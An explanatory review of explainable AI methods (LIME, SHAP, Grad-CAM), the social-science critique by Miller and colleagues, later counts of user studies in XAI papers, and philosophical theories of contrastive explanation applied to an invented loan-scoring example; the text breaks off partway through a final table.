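# What theories of human explanation say against explainable AI, and what came of the criticism

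## What is explainable AI, and what do its standard methods tell a user?

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. These outputs are mostly predictions and decisions, for example that a tumour is malignant, that a photograph shows a wolf, or that an applicant will not repay a loan. The name is fairly recent. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a project of DARPA, the research agency of the US military. But MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s, already had a component for explaining its advice. There is now also a legal reason to explain outputs. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) notes that the European data protection regulation gives people who face automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

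### Learned models and post-hoc explanations

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules and can point to the one behind any output. The developers of a learned model instead supply examples with known answers, such as past loans and whether the borrowers repaid them, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. Nobody chose those numbers for reasons they could later cite. A deep neural network passes its input through many layers of arithmetic, more than 200 in some image classifiers. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses "black box" both for functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and for functions that their owners keep secret. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of a new arrest, is secret and takes more than 130 factors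 as input.

Whether a person can follow a model depends on its size as well as its type. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) proposes a strict test of transparency, in which a person must be able to take the inputs and the model's parameters and work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. A linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, passes with three inputs but fails with thousands, when it may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

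Even an accurate model needs to be inspected. Lipton recounts the case of a model for predicting death from pneumonia that rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Fewer asthmatic patients in the data had died because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

One remedy is to build models simple enough to read. Rudin argues for this wherever the stakes are high, and denies that more complex models are generally more accurate when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or income. Most XAI methods instead leave the model as it is and supply a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. Lundberg and Lee (2017) argue in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that a simple model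 is its own best explanation, but a complex one needs a second, simpler "explanation model" that approximates it. The approximation may be global, covering the model's behaviour as a whole, or local, covering a single output, which is the kind a refused applicant needs.

### Feature attribution and heat maps

Feature attribution gives each of a model's inputs, called features, a number for its share in an output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced one of the best-known methods, LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". LIME makes thousands of altered copies of a case, for instance by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of a photograph. It runs the model on every copy and then fits a small linear model to the results, in which the copies closest to the original count most. The user sees only the handful of features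 with the largest weights in that linear model. If a model predicts that a patient has the flu, the list might show "sneeze" and "headache" as counting for the prediction and "no fatigue" as counting against it. LIME needs no access to the model's internals, so it works on any model, but its weights hold only for inputs close to the original case. If the model is far from linear even there, no short list of weights can describe it well. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that the fitting also adds uncertainty of its own.

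SHAP, the method of Lundberg and Lee, takes its arithmetic from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value is a rule for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Here the players are the features. The payoff is the gap between the model's output for this case and a reference output, usually the average. The calculation starts from the average, which is the best guess when no feature is known. It then reveals the features one at a time, records how far each moves the expected output, and averages these movements over every possible order. The resulting numbers add up exactly to the gap. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of numbers meets three conditions together:

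- The numbers and the reference add up to the model's output.
- A missing feature gets zero.
- If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, that feature's number does not fall.

The proof assumes some rule for what the output would be if certain features were unknown. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the theorem does not specify this rule and that the choice of rule affects the result. The reference is not fixed either, and *The Explanation Game* (2019) lists the usual options as an average output or the output for a "baseline" input, such as an empty text.

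For images, the usual display is a heat map laid over the picture. An early kind, the saliency map of *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), makes a pixel brighter the more a small change to it would alter the score for a class such as "dog". These maps are fine-grained but noisy. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method that works on a late layer of the network, where each channel responds to some larger visual pattern. The method weights each channel by its effect on the score for the chosen class, adds the channels up and keeps only the positive values. The result is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 in some common networks, which software stretches over the picture. On a picture of a cat and a dog, the Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" covers the cat and the map for "boxer" covers the dog, whereas older pixel-level maps for the two classes look nearly identical.

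A heat map shows which part of an image a network relies on, but not how the network uses it. Rudin illustrates this with a photograph of a husky for which the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Grad-CAM partly addresses this similarity by producing class-specific maps, but these still do not show how the network uses the highlighted region. Selvaraju and colleagues concede that a coarse patch over a cat does not show why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular, so they combined their map with a fine-grained one that also highlighted the cat's stripes.

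### Developers, auditors, and people who live with the decision

The person who receives an explanation is the explainee, and different explainees want different things. Developers, for example, look for faults. Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations help with this by deliberately training a flawed classifier. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Because the same students answered both times, the repeated question may account for part of this large change. Ribeiro and colleagues also gave developers' tasks to crowd workers with no training in machine learning,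 who used LIME's word lists to pick the better of two text classifiers and to mark misleading words for removal.

Auditors check whether a model is sound, fair and lawful. In the financial firms that Bhatt and colleagues studied, regulation requires an internal audit of every model in use. The firms want to test whether a small change in an input produces an unexpectedly large change in the output, which would suggest instability. Auditors need to know how the model behaves across many cases, including cases that have not yet come up.

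The third audience is people who use an output or are subject to it, such as a loan officer and an applicant, or a doctor and a patient. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond Technocratic XAI* that the professionals know a lot about their field but little about the technology, and that the applicants and patients know little about either. A loan officer sees hundreds of cases and can learn what the numbers usually look like, while an applicant sees only one. According to *GFGE* (2026), an affected user may ask why an outcome occurred or what could change it, while a developer inspects the data or the structure of the model.

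In practice, these methods have mostly served machine learning engineers. In 2019 or earlier, Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations, most of them members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that studies and develops good practice for AI. Among the organisations that used explanations, feature attribution was the most common technique, Shapley values were its most common form, and machine learning engineers were the most common recipients. One lender, however, gave attributions to its loan officers.

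### A loan application

A small invented example makes it possible to check every explanation against the model itself. A bank scores loan applications by the formula

score = 0.4 × income − 0.5 × debt + 0.2 × years employed − 1.0

with money in units of 10,000 euros, and it grants the loan if the score is 0 or above. One applicant earns 30,000 euros, owes 20,000 and has been in work for two years. Her score is 1.2 − 1.0 + 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.4, and the bank refuses. The typical applicant earns 40,000 euros, owes 10,000, has five years of employment and scores 1.1. Applicants vary, and the table gives the usual spread of each feature, meaning the distance from the typical value that is ordinary among them.

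For a linear model whose inputs vary independently, a feature's SHAP value reduces to its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. The attributions below use the typical applicant's values as the averages.

| Feature | Weight | Applicant | Typical applicant | Usual spread | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years employed | 0.2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.2 × (2 − 5) = −0.6 |
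| Debt | −0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 × (2 − 1) = −0.5 |
| Income | 0.4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.4 × (3 − 4) = −0.4 |

The three numbers add up to −1.5, the difference from the typical score of 1.1 to the applicant's −0.4. Years employed ranks first among the three.

Suppose the bank sends the applicant the last column, in that order. She learns that all three features counted against her and by how much, relative to someone typical. She does not learn that she missed the threshold by only 0.4, because the list shows numbers that total −1.5 but leaves out the threshold. She would have got the loan if any one of the three features had been at its typical value. A typical income would bring her score to 0, typical debt to 0.1, and a typical employment record to 0.2. The ranking therefore makes no difference to the bank's decision, since all three shortfalls were needed for the refusal.

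The list is no better as a guide to what she should do next. Each attribution multiplies a feature's weight by her distance from the typical value, but she needs to know the two separately. Another year of employment would add only 0.2 to her score, whereas paying off 10,000 euros of debt would add 0.5. Employment tops the list because she is three years short of the typical value, and only time can change that. To find out which change would be enough, she would also need the weights and the threshold. Counterfactual explanations, which give such changes directly, are a separate family of methods. She also can't tell which of her three values is unusual, because the list doesn't show how much each one normally varies.

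She may not notice that the list depends on a comparison. If the bank compared her application with an input of all zeros instead, the starting score would be −1.0 and the attributions would be +1.2 for income, −1.0 for debt and +0.4 for years employed. Her two years of work would then count in her favour. Both lists are arithmetically correct for the same model and the same applicant.

Martens and colleagues distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". Attributions of this kind address only the first question. A model may use years of employment because they correlated with repayment in past data, so the weight of 0.2 on that feature is not evidence that more years in work make anyone more able to repay.

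These shortcomings don't make the list false, and two terms help to classify them. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, whether or not it is faithful.

The loan list does well by the first standard, since every number in it follows from the bank's formula. But the applicant asked why the bank had turned her down, and she received a list dividing 1.5 points among three inputs. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) argued that most XAI research relied on the researchers' own intuition of a good explanation, and proposed starting from the explanations people give one another in everyday life. This raises the question of whether a list like hers is what people mean by an explanation.

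## Did explainable AI researchers build explanations for themselves?

Miller's criticism goes back to a complaint about software design. In *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*, Alan Cooper argued that software is often hard to use because programmers, rather than interaction designers, make the design decisions and design for themselves. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) adapted Cooper's title for the subtitle of *Explainable AI* and warned that XAI risked a similar problem. Most AI researchers, they wrote, were building explanatory agents "for ourselves, rather than for the intended users".

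Miller and colleagues admitted that their title was a joke, but they meant the parallel seriously. A model's developers understand it better than anyone, and they usually decide what counts as a good explanation of it. Miller argued in his review that these experts are in the wrong position to judge what is useful to a layperson. The bank's list of attributions may seem clear to an engineer who knows the threshold and the comparison behind the numbers, but the applicant knows neither. Miller and colleagues recommended that researchers build on what philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists had already learned about explanation, and that they evaluate their methods with data from experiments on people.

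### What the critics found missing

For his review, Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from the social sciences. He drew four findings from them that, he believed, most people working on AI did not know:

- Explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another.
- Explanations are selected. People pick one or two causes out of many, and cognitive biases influence the choice.
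- Probabilities probably don't matter. Citing a statistical relationship is less effective than citing a cause, and the likeliest explanation is not always the best one for the person who asked.
- Explanations are social. An explainer passes on knowledge in an interaction and fits it to what the explainee seems to believe already.

These findings concern everyday explanation, in which someone says why a particular event or decision came about. The bank's list of attributions is a poor explanation by most of them. It doesn't state its comparison, it gives all three inputs instead of selecting among them, and it offers the applicant no way to ask a follow-up question. Only the finding about probabilities doesn't count against the list, because the list cites no probabilities.

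Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, adopted Miller's account of human explanation and added a criticism of the methods themselves. They observed that most XAI research produces simple approximations of complicated models, as LIME does, and compared these approximations to scientific models. Newtonian physics, for example, is accurate enough for much everyday engineering, but not for work at very large or very small scales that requires high precision. Physicists know these limits and switch to another theory when they reach them. An approximation can mislead a person who receives it as "the explanation" of a decision, because that person may not know it has limits.

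One of their examples, adapted from Miller, shows how this happens. Suppose someone believes a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee. If told it has three wings, they will still think it is a bee, one that has lost a wing, but if told it has two, they may decide it is a fly. No single weight for "number of wings" describes both reactions, so a linear approximation has to get one of them wrong. Which one depends on the range of cases it was fitted to.

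Mittelstadt and colleagues nevertheless thought such approximations useful to experts, and called them a "do it yourself kit" for explanations. With the bank's scoring formula, for example, an engineer can enter any debt figure and read off the new score, so she can answer the applicant's question even though the formula does not state the answer. If the bank used a neural network and explained it with LIME, the weights for this applicant might be badly wrong for someone with twice the income. An engineer would know to check this, but the applicant would have no reason to suspect it.

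### The survey of 23 papers

The charge that researchers build for themselves contains three claims: that they ignore social science, that they do not test explanations on people, and that their explanations fail users. Miller and colleagues collected evidence on the first two. They started with the 23 papers that were on the "Related Work" list of a 2017 XAI workshop on 16 May that year. The organisers had asked the community to send in papers, and Miller and his two colleagues had contributed none, so their argument did not influence the selection. They left out one paper because it was a survey of the cognitive science of explanation, and judged 17 of the remaining 22 to be about explainable AI.

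They scored each paper on two criteria. For "data driven", a paper received 1 if it cited at least one suitable work from the social sciences. Such a work had to be mainly about how people explain things or attribute causes, and had to rest on experiments with people. It also had to come from outside computer science or contribute to the understanding of explanation in general. A paper received 2 if it also described an algorithm for generating explanations that its authors had derived from such research. For "validation", a paper received 1 if its own evaluation used data from behavioural studies with people. These are the results for the 17 papers on the topic:

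| Criterion | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Unclear or not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data driven | 11 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Validation | 10 | 4 | – | 3 |

Miller and colleagues write in their text that only four papers cited relevant social science and that one of these built a model on it. Their table lists one more, for a total of five, and the paper-by-paper scores in their appendix agree with the table, so the correct number is five of 17, or 29%. There may be a sixth, since they could not find one reference that might have qualified.

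The only score of 2 is also doubtful. It went to a 2005 article by Sørmo, Cassens and Aamodt on explanation in case-based reasoning, a technique that solves new problems by recalling similar old ones. The appendix lists the article as a survey and exempts it from the validation criterion because surveys present no algorithm or model to evaluate. But the score of 2 was reserved for papers that describe an algorithm. On a strict reading, then, none of the 17 papers had based a method on social science.

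Testing on people was about as common as citing social science. Fourteen papers presented something that could be tested, and four of them had a human evaluation. These four included the LIME paper and a 2004 paper on a system for small-unit military tactics, in which, according to a later review, the term XAI first appeared. The appendix also shows that none of the four cited social science, though Miller and colleagues did not remark on this. Of the five papers that did cite social science, two presented nothing that could be tested.

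Miller and colleagues praised the "remarkable work" of LIME's developers and noted that the developers had learned how people judge explanations by running a series of experiments. Researchers can therefore ignore the literature on explanation and still take users seriously. But Miller and colleagues added that many researchers cannot run such experiments, and that the existing literature is a sound place for them to start. This makes social science a substitute for experiments, which is a weaker claim than saying that good explanations require it.

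Later authors have misreported these results in ways that make the field look worse than it was. Mittelstadt and colleagues wrote that none of the papers on the list used social science on explanation, but five did. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, wrote that none of the 23 included any empirical testing, but four on-topic papers and one off-topic paper had a human evaluation. They also described the 23 as papers published at the workshop, but these were background reading, some of it decades old.

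Even the correct figures are weak evidence, because the survey covered only 17 papers and one paper moves the share by about six percentage points. Miller and colleagues called the survey "merely illustrative" and also relied on their wider reading, which nobody else can check.

### Later counts

No later study directly repeats the 2017 survey's analysis of citations. *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) collected 5,199 XAI papers dating up to the end of 2022 and ranked the works they cite. Among the computer science works cited by XAI papers from computer science, LIME and SHAP ranked highest and Miller's review came ninth. The philosophy work these papers cited most was *Contrastive Explanation*, a 1990 article by the philosopher Peter Lipton. Just ten works accounted for 32% of their citations to philosophy.

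These percentages are shares of citations, whereas the 2017 survey measured how many XAI papers cite any social science at all. A citation also doesn't mean that a paper relies on a sound theory. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), in which Hempel and Oppenheim treated explanation as logical deduction, is tied for third place among the philosophical works. Miller and colleagues had specifically warned against building on this model because researchers on human explanation no longer consider it valid.

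*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) examined 312 papers that had introduced an XAI method at twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 22% included a user study, and a third offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable. Over those years, the share with only anecdotal evidence fell and numerical tests without people became somewhat more common, but the share with user studies stayed at about 20%. Few of the user studies involved the intended users. Only 23% of them recruited experts in the field of application, or about 5% of all 312 papers.

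Suh and colleagues found a far lower figure. With a librarian's help, they found 18,254 XAI papers in Scopus, a large database of research literature. They then searched the titles and abstracts for signs of human involvement, which left 253 papers. After removing 16 that were off topic, they read the rest and found that 128 had tested an explanation on people. That is 0.7% of the 18,254 papers, which is the source of the "fewer than 1%" in their title.

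This percentage is probably much too low. The search required a word such as "user" or "human" just before "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" or "interview". It left out "study", so an abstract that mentioned only "a user study with 40 participants" would not have matched, although "user study" is a standard name for this kind of research. Suh and colleagues counted all 18,001 papers outside the search results as untested without reading them. They argued that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%, but Nauta and colleagues found a share about thirty times theirs.

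Part of that gap may reflect a real difference between the papers the two groups counted. Nauta and colleagues included only papers that introduced a method. The Scopus search also included papers that use explanations for scientific discovery, and Suh and colleagues consider a broad human evaluation unnecessary for that purpose.

All 237 papers that they read had a phrase like "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract, but 109 of them (46%) did not test the explanations on people. Some of these compared the output with labels that people had supplied earlier. Others claimed that their method was explainable by design and needed no test. The tests in the remaining 128 were often weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and some had only two or three expert participants. Many asked participants little more than whether they found the output explainable,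 or had them compare it with an alternative that was plainly worse.

Eleven of the 253 papers cited Miller, Howe and Sonenberg's criticism, and six of those eleven had tested their explanations on people. This is close to the rate among the other papers, though eleven papers are too few to show whether citing the criticism made a difference.

In the newest count, *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 recent XAI papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the main machine learning conferences. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method as their main contribution, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, and 11% claimed to include a user study. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88%. The 11% is a rough figure, because an error rate of around 12% is as large as the share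 itself, but it was fairly stable across six conferences, ranging from about 9% to 11%.

| Count | Papers | Where they appeared | Share tested on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 14 | Workshop reading list, 1991–2017 | 29% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 | Twelve computer science conferences, 2014–2020 | 22% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 | Scopus database | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 | NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | 11% |
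| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 79 | CVPR 2025 (computer vision) | 19% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 108 | ACL 2025 (language processing) | 20% |

The table suggests that between a tenth and a fifth of XAI papers at leading AI conferences report a test on people, and that the criticism of 2017 did not visibly raise this share. The difference between 22% and 11% does not establish a decline, because the conferences and counting methods differ, and the two 2025 conferences in the last rows are again near 20%. The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues does not cover conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

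### Does every method need a user study?

A low share would be less worrying if some methods did not need a user study. Miller and colleagues did not ask for one in every paper, and accepted indirect tests, especially for methods in early development. Nauta and colleagues collected stronger objections to user studies, which cost time and money and produce results that are hard to replicate. Critics say the online platforms where researchers often recruit participants are poorly regulated and pay poorly. Some researchers also argue that participants favour simple explanations close to what they already expect, which disadvantages methods that reflect the model more accurately.

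The classifier from Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment, which had learned to recognise wolves by the snow around them, shows why this last objection matters. An accurate explanation of its output highlights the snow, but participants who rated explanations by how sensible they looked might prefer a false one that highlighted the animal's face. Their ratings would then measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. Tests without people are the right way to find out whether an explanation matches the model, so the 56% of papers that claim to test faithfulness don't need human participants for that purpose.

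But a faithful explanation can be useless to the person who gets it, and no test on the model alone will reveal this. Moshkovitz and colleagues propose user studies that avoid the objection by measuring whether people perform a particular task better with the explanation, instead of asking whether they find it plausible or satisfying. In the wolf example, the task would be to detect that the classifier is flawed, and highlighting the snow would help people do that. The bias towards comfortable explanations is therefore a much stronger argument against opinion surveys than against testing on people.

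### Developers as the intended users

Cooper's complaint applies only if the programmer and the intended user are different people. An engineer who builds a debugging tool for other engineers differs little, if at all, from its users. Debugging has been a main use of explanations in practice. Bhatt and colleagues found in their interviews that engineers were the main recipients of explanations. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study with engineers of news recommendation systems, still cites those interviews as evidence that engineers use explanations mainly for debugging and model development.

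Moshkovitz and colleagues more recently surveyed 34 people, 71% of them at universities, about a recent project each had worked on that involved explanations. Respondents could name several intended audiences. Machine learning researchers and practitioners were named by 21, experts in other fields by 17, and non-experts by 10. So most did build for people like themselves, but many also meant to reach others. But only four had run a user study, and 15 reported difficulty explaining the results to end users. When choosing a method, more respondents went by ease of use or good documentation (53%) than by the rigor of the research behind it (29%). The sample is small and mostly academic, so it gives little evidence about banks or hospitals.

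The critics' texts allow for explanations aimed at developers. Miller was writing about explanations for laypeople, and Mittelstadt and colleagues considered approximations useful when experts use them. The charge therefore applies to a method that researchers recommend for patients or loan applicants but have tried only on themselves, and not to a tool that they offer to developers for debugging.

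Cooper's analogy also assumes that people who design for themselves end up with something that suits them, which is uncertain in XAI. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* summarises research finding that data scientists often trust explanation tools too much and misuse them, and that engineers with different backgrounds and tasks need different explanations. Suh and colleagues point to an experiment in which experts greatly overestimated how well they understood explanation methods they had helped to design. A developer's confidence in an explanation is therefore weak evidence that it works, even for developers.

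Existing studies make it hard to tell how much a background in AI changes the way people read explanations, because most do not record participants' backgrounds. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviewed 121 user studies, and only 34 reported what the participants knew about AI. Readers of the other 87 cannot tell whether the participants were more like the engineer at the bank or the applicant. Many of the studies that Suh and colleagues read recruited college students, even to test tools meant for doctors or pilots.

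None of these counts measures whether explanations fail the people who receive them, since an untested explanation may work well and a tested one may have failed. Of the 34 respondents, 15 said that the method had helped significantly with their goals, and 11 said moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that satisfied people may have been more willing to answer, and that practitioners in earlier research were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. The respondents were also judging by their own goals, which were often to debug a model or find patterns in data. An engineer at the bank who wanted to confirm that high debt lowers a score could call the list of attributions a success, even though it does not tell the applicant how to get the loan.

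## What does it mean to explain why one thing happened rather than another?

Whether the bank's list of attributions is a good answer depends on what the applicant asked. "Why did the bank refuse my loan?" can mean at least three things. She may want to know why the bank refused the loan instead of granting it, why it lent to her colleague but not to her, or why it refused her now when it lent to her last year. Philosophers worked out in the 1980s why each version needs a different answer, and Miller's finding that explanations are contrastive draws on their work.

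### Why-questions and their alternatives

A journalist supposedly asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied, "That's where the money is." The philosopher Alan Garfinkel used this story in *Forms of Explanation* (1981), as Miller recounts in *Contrastive explanation* (2021). Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed rather than leaving other people's money alone. Garfinkel concluded that people always explain a state of affairs together with "a definite space of alternatives" to it.

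Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*, made the same point about the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?", and thought that Bengt Hannson had made it first in an unpublished manuscript of 1974. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer if the alternative was to hand the apple back to Eve untouched. It is a bad answer if the alternative was to eat some other fruit. Van Fraassen therefore described a why-question as a triple ⟨P, X, R⟩:

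- P, the topic, is the statement to explain, such as "the bank refused her loan".
- X, the contrast class, is a set of alternatives that includes the topic.
- R, the relevance relation, determines what kind of fact counts as a reason.

The relevance relation can change which answer is wanted even when the alternatives stay the same. A father who asks his son why the porch light is on usually wants an answer like "we are expecting company". If they are rewiring the house and he fears a short circuit, he wants an answer about the switch.

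According to van Fraassen, a why-question presupposes that its topic is true, that the alternatives in its contrast class are false, and that at least one relevant reason is true. The question may still have no good answer, because a good answer has to favour the topic over the alternatives. His example is paresis, a late complication of syphilis that most untreated patients never develop. If a mother asks why her eldest son has it and his brothers don't, the answer is that he had untreated syphilis. But suppose the other members of his country club all had untreated syphilis too, and someone asks why he has paresis and they don't. That question has no answer, even though syphilis is just as much a cause of his illness.

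The weak point of this account is that van Fraassen left the relevance relation to context. Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, objected that without constraints on this relation, anything could count as an explanation of anything. If he added constraints, they argued, he would have to accept what he denied, that theories have an objective virtue besides fitting the observed phenomena. The objection is serious for a general theory of science but matters less for the bank's model, because the formula shows which facts the decision depends on.

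The psychologist Denis Hilton applied the idea to everyday explanation in 1990. He wrote that people explain why a puzzling event occurred in the case at hand and not in some contrast case.

### Lipton's difference condition

In his 1990 article *Contrastive Explanation*, the philosopher Peter Lipton (not Zachary Lipton, who devised the strict test of transparency) proposed a rule for which causes answer a contrastive question. In "why P rather than Q?", he called P the fact and Q the foil. His difference condition requires the answer to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Smith's syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis if Jones did not have syphilis, but not if both had it.

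In *Making a Difference*, Lipton defended this rule against two rivals. Dennis Temple had suggested that an explainer explains P and then points out that P ruled out Q. But P often does not rule out Q. Smith's illness, for example, did not protect Jones from getting it too. Temple's account also gives the same answer whatever the foil, even when the foil matters. If Johnson runs unusually well at high altitude, the altitude of the track may explain why he beat Christie, but not why he beat Williams, who runs just as well there.

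David Lewis had proposed explaining why P happened rather than Q by citing a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened. For example, Lewis went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford because Monash had invited him, and that invitation would not have caused a trip to Oxford. Lipton replied that if Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test but would no longer explain why he chose Monash. The difference condition correctly rules out this explanation because Oxford's invitation is the counterpart of Monash's.

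A foil is an alternative outcome, such as the bank granting the loan. It differs from the counterfactual that people use to test whether something was a cause, which starts from an alternative cause. To test whether the applicant's debt caused the refusal, one imagines that she owed 10,000 euros instead of 20,000. Her score would then have been 0.1 and the bank would have granted the loan, so the debt was a cause.

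Starting from the foil means reasoning backwards from an outcome that didn't happen to what must have been different earlier. Lipton observed that questions about what would have been different are usually too vague to answer. If the bank had granted the loan, it might have been because the applicant earned more, owed less or had worked longer. He argued that a well-chosen foil removes much of this vagueness because it holds fixed everything the two cases have in common. The person asking doesn't need to know what those common features are.

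Lipton admitted that his rule was incomplete. He had no principled definition of a "corresponding" event, and he left open what to say when fact and foil differ in several ways, especially if the differences work against each other. He also noted that the rule works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare.

### Three contrasts in the loan model

In 2002, Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber classified contrastive questions by what they compare. A P-contrast (P for property) compares two properties of one object, an O-contrast compares two objects, and a T-contrast compares one object at two times. Each of the applicant's three possible questions is of a different type. The O-contrast compares her with a colleague who has the same income and years of employment but owes only 10,000 euros. The T-contrast compares her with herself last year, when she earned 50,000 euros, owed 20,000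 and had been employed for one year.

| Contrast | Question | Score now | Score in the other case | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-contrast | Why did the bank refuse my loan rather than grant it? | −0.4 | 0 or more (imagined) | Income, debt or years employed |
| O-contrast | Why did it refuse my loan but grant my colleague's? | −0.4 | 0.1 | Debt |
| T-contrast | Why did it refuse my loan now but grant one last year? | −0.4 | 0.2 | Income |

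The comparison with the colleague is simple because only the debt differs. Two things have changed since last year. Her income fell by 20,000 euros, which took 0.8 off her score, and she gained a year of employment, which added 0.2. Only the fall in income contributed to the refusal.

When an applicant asks why the bank refused her loan rather than granting it, she has no second applicant or earlier date to compare with, which would narrow the possible explanations. An income of 40,000 euros, a debt of 12,000 euros or four years of employment would each have been enough on its own to get the loan, so each of the three features can explain the refusal.

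The bank's list of attributions fits none of these questions. It in effect compares her with a typical applicant (an O-contrast), whom she never asked about. It puts years of employment first, although this feature explains neither the difference from her colleague nor the difference from last year. Income comes last, although it alone explains the difference from last year.

In *Causation, Unification, and the Adequacy of Explanations of Facts* (2009), Weber and Van Bouwel later connected contrasts to people's motives for asking. They imagined two neighbouring cities that had always had cholera outbreaks together after heavy rain. One year only one city has an outbreak, because the other has just finished building sewers. The lack of sewers is a useful explanation because the city with cholera can build them. For practical questions like this, Weber and Van Bouwel required the difference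 to be both a cause and something people can change. The applicant can change her debt more easily than her years of employment.

### Structural causal models and actual causes

So far, these answers come from looking at the formula and judging what mattered. Miller used structural causal models to turn such judgements into definitions that a program can apply. In these models, outside factors set some of the variables, and equations determine the rest. To work out a counterfactual, one replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value and recalculates everything that depends on it.

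For the loan, the variables are income, debt, years employed and the decision. The applicant's circumstances set the first three, and the bank's formula determines the decision. The model represents the causes of the bank's decision, not of repayment. Miller makes the same distinction for a program that identifies spiders by their eight legs, which cause the program's answer but don't make the animal a spider.

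Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used these models to define the actual causes of a particular event. In the simplified version that Halpern published in 2015 and Miller adopted, a set of variable values is an actual cause of an event if it meets three conditions:

1. The variables really had these values, and the event really happened.
2. With some of the other variables held at their actual values, different values for this set would have prevented the event.
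3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

Holding other variables fixed makes it possible to identify a cause even when a backup would have produced the same effect. Weber and Van Bouwel retell an example by the philosopher Ned Hall in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock gets there first. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle without her throw, so a simple test of what would have happened wrongly implies that her throw was not a cause. But Billy's rock never hit the bottle. With that fact held fixed, the bottle survives if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw was a cause.

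The last condition removes irrelevant extras, but a cause can still include more than one variable. Miller describes a program that checks the labels on pictures of insects and spiders, and passes a picture if either the label or the program's own classification is missing. If both are missing, the picture still passes when only one is filled in, so the two gaps together are the cause of its passing.

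In the loan example, income, debt and years employed are each an actual cause of the refusal, because a large enough change in any one would have reversed it. The definition gives no basis for choosing among them.

### Miller's definitions for one situation and for two

Miller narrowed the choice by defining causes for a pair of outcomes instead of a single event. He distinguished "counterfactual" questions, which contrast an actual outcome with an imagined one in the same situation, from "bi-factual" questions, which contrast outcomes that both occurred in different situations. P-contrasts are counterfactual, while O-contrasts and T-contrasts are bi-factual. The answer to either kind of question is a pair of values for the same variable or variables, such as "a debt of 20,000 euros as opposed to 10,000".

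The pair of values that answers a bi-factual question must meet four conditions. The value in the present case must be at least part of an actual cause of the present outcome, and the value in the other case must be at least part of an actual cause of the other outcome. The two values must differ, which is Lipton's difference condition. The set of variables must be as large as these requirements allow. A counterfactual question has no second case, so the explainer has to find an imaginary situation, possible under the model, in which the other value would help to cause the foil.

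The table applies the bi-factual definition to the question about last year.

| Feature | Now | Last year | Cause of the refusal now? | Cause of the approval last year? | Different? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3 | 5 | Yes: 4 would have reversed it | Yes: 4 would have reversed it | Yes |
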